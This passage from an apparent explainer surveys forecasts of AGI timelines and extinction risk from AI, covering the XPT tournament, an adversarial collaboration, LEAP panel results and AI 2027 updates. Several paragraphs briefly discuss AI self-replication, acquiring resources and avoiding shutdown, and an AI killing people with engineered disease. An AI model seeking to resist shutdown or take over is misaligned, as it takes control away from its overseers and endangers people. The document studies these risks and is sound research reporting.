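Multiplying medians is crude, and the survey didn't require AI to be the cause of the extinction. Still, differences in timing account for a factor of about 1.5 and differences in expected danger for a factor of about six, so most of the disagreement would remain if both groups expected AGI at the same time.

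Participants disagreed about how hard it would be for an AI to kill everybody, but this can't explain much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Those who doubted the danger often argued that it would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or some new technology, and might need to succeed only once. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that superforecasters thought about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, and AI experts about one in four. The two groups disagreed far more about how likely AI was to kill even a tenth of humanity.

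That depends on other questions, which the teams also argued over. The less worried participants expected AI progress to slow. They also thought researchers would learn to make AI systems share human values and people would keep risky systems away from anything critical. The more worried participants thought companies and governments would hand over control to AI because doing so would be much more efficient.

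### Did the experts select themselves for concern?

The organisers had no list of all AI experts to sample from, so they approached laboratories, companies and think tanks, asked their contacts to spread the word, and posted *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 500 people applied. Of the experts who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum post, argues that a typical AI expert would probably estimate a lower risk than the XPT's experts did, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer.

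Karger told 80,000 Hours that selection could also have worked the other way. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy to join, and three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting. He was reassured that the experts' figures resembled those from earlier surveys. But people also chose whether to answer those surveys, so the surveys may have the same bias.

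The forecasts for other threats fit the idea that people study what they fear. Nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, which is close to the ratio for AI. Both groups put extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%. So experts were gloomier than superforecasters about the man-made threats they specialised in, but not about every threat. Either worry drew them to the field or they learned something there that outsiders hadn't. The XPT can't distinguish between these explanations.

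Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well, as measured by a reciprocal score, tended to give lower risks themselves. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this score, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, lower than the median for all superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the low numbers are right, because the top fifth was five people, and superforecasters scored better than experts only because they predicted one another better, which is easier in a small community whose members have talked for years.

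Not all skilled forecasters think the risk is low. Even the five Samotsvety members from outside effective altruism gave a 14% chance of an AI takeover this century.

### Can anyone judge such small probabilities?

Research on forecasting mostly covers events with probabilities between 20% and 80%. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. Karger's interviewer guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of being killed by lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true value of about one in 50,000.

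The institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million. The second answer may be no better than the first, because when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, some people just picked the lowest number left.

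At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried this on superforecasters or experts. An employee who commented on the announcement expected a smaller effect in those groups, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. The effect is a good reason to distrust the exact size of either group's figure, but it would explain the gap between the groups only if it distorted one group's answers more than the other's. Their agreement about asteroids suggests that both could estimate very small probabilities when they had a historical record to work from.

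### Why did debate move so few people?

At the start, before seeing one another's answers, superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and AI experts gave 6%. By the end, superforecasters gave 0.38% and experts gave 3%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Persuasion may not explain the change, because the news changed over those months and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much.

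Participants blamed the format, in which they argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another suspected that belonging to a team had made both sides stubborn. Karger saw some excellent exchanges and others that resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

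Karger and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, which is that nobody will be embarrassed in 2100 by a wrong forecast. People who could soon be proved wrong have a motive to look for their own mistakes, but these participants could look for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The rewards didn't counter this, since a participant could know exactly what the other side thought, reject it, and still score well.

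Another possible explanation is that too few participants knew enough about AI. The tournament covered many subjects, and some people were reading about AI risk for the first time. The institute tested this explanation in its next project.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers picked 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, because their forecasts of AI risk were very low. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned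 participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though several of its members attributed the change to outside events. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain why these sceptics' estimates stayed low. A typical superforecaster might have changed their estimate more, since the organisers had chosen people from the two extremes.

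The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that will mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. The XPT had done badly at this. As the institute explained in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, if worried and unworried people expect the same things to happen by 2030, what happens by then won't show who is right about 2100.

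Of about 40 candidate questions, the one likely to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened their risk forecast would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if it didn't happen. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Most of that would have to come from the concerned side, because the sceptics' forecast would rise by less than a point even if models clearly demonstrated these abilities.

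Other questions mattered to only one side. The concerned group would change its forecast most if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed theirs, while the sceptics would change theirs most if superforecasters did. Each group gave much less weight to the other's experts. Whether major powers would fight a year-long war was a strong crux for the concerned group. Strong cruxes for the sceptics included whether an AI would deliberately swing an election and whether new technology would emerge that could kill everyone. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress, though often debated, mattered little. The project tested these questions only one at a time, so several surprises in the same direction could move people further than they expected.

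The two sides agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but hold back from using it widely because of a collective decision or the cost.

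The two groups' dates are four centuries apart because they had different ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Superforecasters approach most questions this way, by looking for a base rate, meaning how often such things have happened before. The concerned group also had a precedent, which was that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. They took this to mean that the appearance of a more intelligent species is usually bad for the others. Base rates can't settle the disagreement until people agree on which past events AI resembles.

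The gap in forecasts of economic growth is weaker evidence of the sceptical habit than it seems, because few experts answered the question in the XPT. Superforecasters gave about a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while five AI experts gave 25%. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the later survey, their median was 5%.

The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One commenter on the project thought the group had to rely on them, because sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who expects one has to explain why the future will be different. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an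 argument is weak. But the organisers had picked those people for their very low forecasts, which weakens this reply.

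## Whose forecasts of AI have held up?

No forecast of AGI has come due yet, so forecasters can only be scored on smaller questions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the XPT, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

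On AI the two groups came apart. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
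| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how much the questions overlap. If they were independent, the probabilities would multiply, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four measure how well AI does on exams, and two are about maths, so anyone who misjudged one probably misjudged the rest. Counted as a single question, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. None of them tests forecasts of when AI could replace workers or whether it would be dangerous.

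The experts may also have expected more change from technology in general. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The climate and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

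Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical participant, about as much as theory predicts. But the median only weakly beat a rule of predicting no change, and it did not beat a rule of extending the current trend. Many of the questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A trend rule is also harder to apply to AGI, since someone must first choose which trend to extend and how far.

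The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive views on long-run risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. The results so far therefore give no reason to prefer either side's estimate of the danger from AI. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids two of the XPT's weaknesses, because it includes far more AI experts and the institute can ask them the same question again later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, whom the institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

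Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reports no statistically significant difference between them on 69% of the relevant forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters expected less progress 86% of the time. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, though individuals within each group disagreed widely.

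In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, compared recent forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic about AI progress, that experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

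| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
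| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The first three are clear misses. The fourth is less clear, because LEAP had shown its panel an outdated baseline. Murphy and colleagues explain that respondents saw a figure of 2% of US work hours, from an early version of a study whose revised version implies about 4.1%. Panellists who forecast 4% were therefore expecting use to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, use grew by only about 40%, and those panellists overestimated the growth.

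LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, needs even more care. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He calls his forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 "woefully off". But the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, at least two years after publication. Even if the solution is right, it can't count before late 2028. If Todd was answering LEAP's question, his 7% was too high, even though he had badly underestimated AI's ability.

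Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, found the rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said that a solution might be close. The median forecasts for 2030 were about half that, at 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. We can't tell how much of that caution was about procedure rather than mathematics.

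The experts didn't do well in a survey with no such rule either. Todd cites a December 2024 poll of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to score. He does report some results that favor slower forecasts. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. Some of the slower forecasts can't be scored yet. The median LEAP expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while superforecasters expected 8%. Mayland's reason for caution was that regulation and manufacturing hold back a technology that already works.

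Not everyone underestimated progress on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on a coding benchmark and too low on a hacking benchmark, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They also expected three leading companies to make $16 billion in combined revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. People with shorter timelines were no more accurate than people with longer ones, so here too short-run accuracy didn't help settle the long-run disagreement.

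### When does the panel expect AGI?

The first LEAP wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though she thinks it has no chance of winning the vote. The institute corrected its launch post on 25 November 2025.

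A second criticism was that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It described AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and the survey offered nothing slower. A LEAP author replied that panellists expecting less could still pick "slow" as the best match. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means the 28% vote share for "slow" covers anything from useful assistants to a complete standstill.

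LEAP asked about AGI more carefully in its April and May 2026 wave. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens.

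The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive this century. The median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and including it would make them later.

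| Year | Experts' probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Multiplying medians is only approximate, but it puts the experts' 50% date in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' overall probability by 2047 is also about 40%.

In the XPT, superforecasters had expected AGI fourteen years later than AI experts did. The two projects used different definitions and different people, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Better evidence comes from a question LEAP asked in both 2025 and 2026, about how AI's impact by 2040 will rank against that of past technologies on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters' most common choice went from a "technology of the decade",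 like credit cards, to a "technology of the century", like electricity.

Superforecasters had also become more optimistic than experts about AI coding agents. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts said 2030. Both groups seem to have been too cautious about the near term. They expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel may give earlier dates now, because the survey came before the autumn's advances in mathematics and METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic.

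### How the individual models have done

Cotra's biological anchors forecast had a median of around 2050, so it is too early to judge its date, but its inputs can be checked, and most were good. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with roughly predicting both the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. Her serious mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate is about 200%.

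As Astral Codex Ten explains, the image-classifier paper she relied on measured progress on an old, easy task, for which the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a system nobody has built. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, frontier tasks than easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction.

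In the simplified version of the model, correcting the algorithmic figure alone cuts the wait for AGI from 22 years to 13, and correcting the rest cuts it by only one more year. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into Davidson's version of the model, it forecast AGI in 2030. The model's structure has therefore held up better than its original forecast, although we don't yet know whether 2030 is right.

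In April 2025 the AI Futures Project made a forecast that was much easier to prove wrong. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI would automate its own development during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. In early 2026 the project estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised this estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted clear misses, such as a prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

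The authors scored their own forecasts, and an average over many measures can hide a failure on the most important one. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. AI's measured boost to software research, which the rest of the scenario depends on, was only 17% of the prediction. An author replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's figure. Todd's figures support this. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

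Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates away from 2027 and then back towards it. Over 2025 their median dates for full coding automation moved several years later. In April 2026 Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028. One reason the AI Futures Project gave was that METR's time horizons were growing faster. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Claude model, cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, based on judgement rather than measurement. In August Lifland wrote that he was glad he had originally chosen a later date than his model's.

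By 10 November all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than coding automation, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone nearest to AGI, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much, so they aren't directly comparable with Metaculus's or LEAP's.

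METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. They took it to mean that AI is already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If so, the boost came five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, and what had been the scenario's weakest measure is now one of its best. Their newer model, however, failed to predict this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a boost that large by November below 4%.

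Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is less impressive because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

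A reader who accepted the original scenario and ignored every update would now nearly agree with its authors. This doesn't justify ignoring updates, because the November forecast could also be wrong. Metaculus's median also moved to a later date during 2025 and to an earlier one during 2026, so the pooled forecast did not avoid this swing.

### AI systems as forecasters

In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* presented an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters. Several more systems had reached that level by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts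 of several models.

Some ForecastBench questions are about data series such as share prices, where a machine's ability to keep looking things up is a large advantage. Others come from prediction sites and more often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the second kind too. However, its lead is well within the margin of error, and the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. A system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, when it can be scored only on questions that resolved within weeks.

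Skill on such questions may not carry over to harder ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the best superforecasters were still ahead of AI on conditional questions. Questions about AI policy are often conditional, and so is any forecast of the danger AGI would pose if it arrived.

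AI systems have made the same mistake as people when forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.
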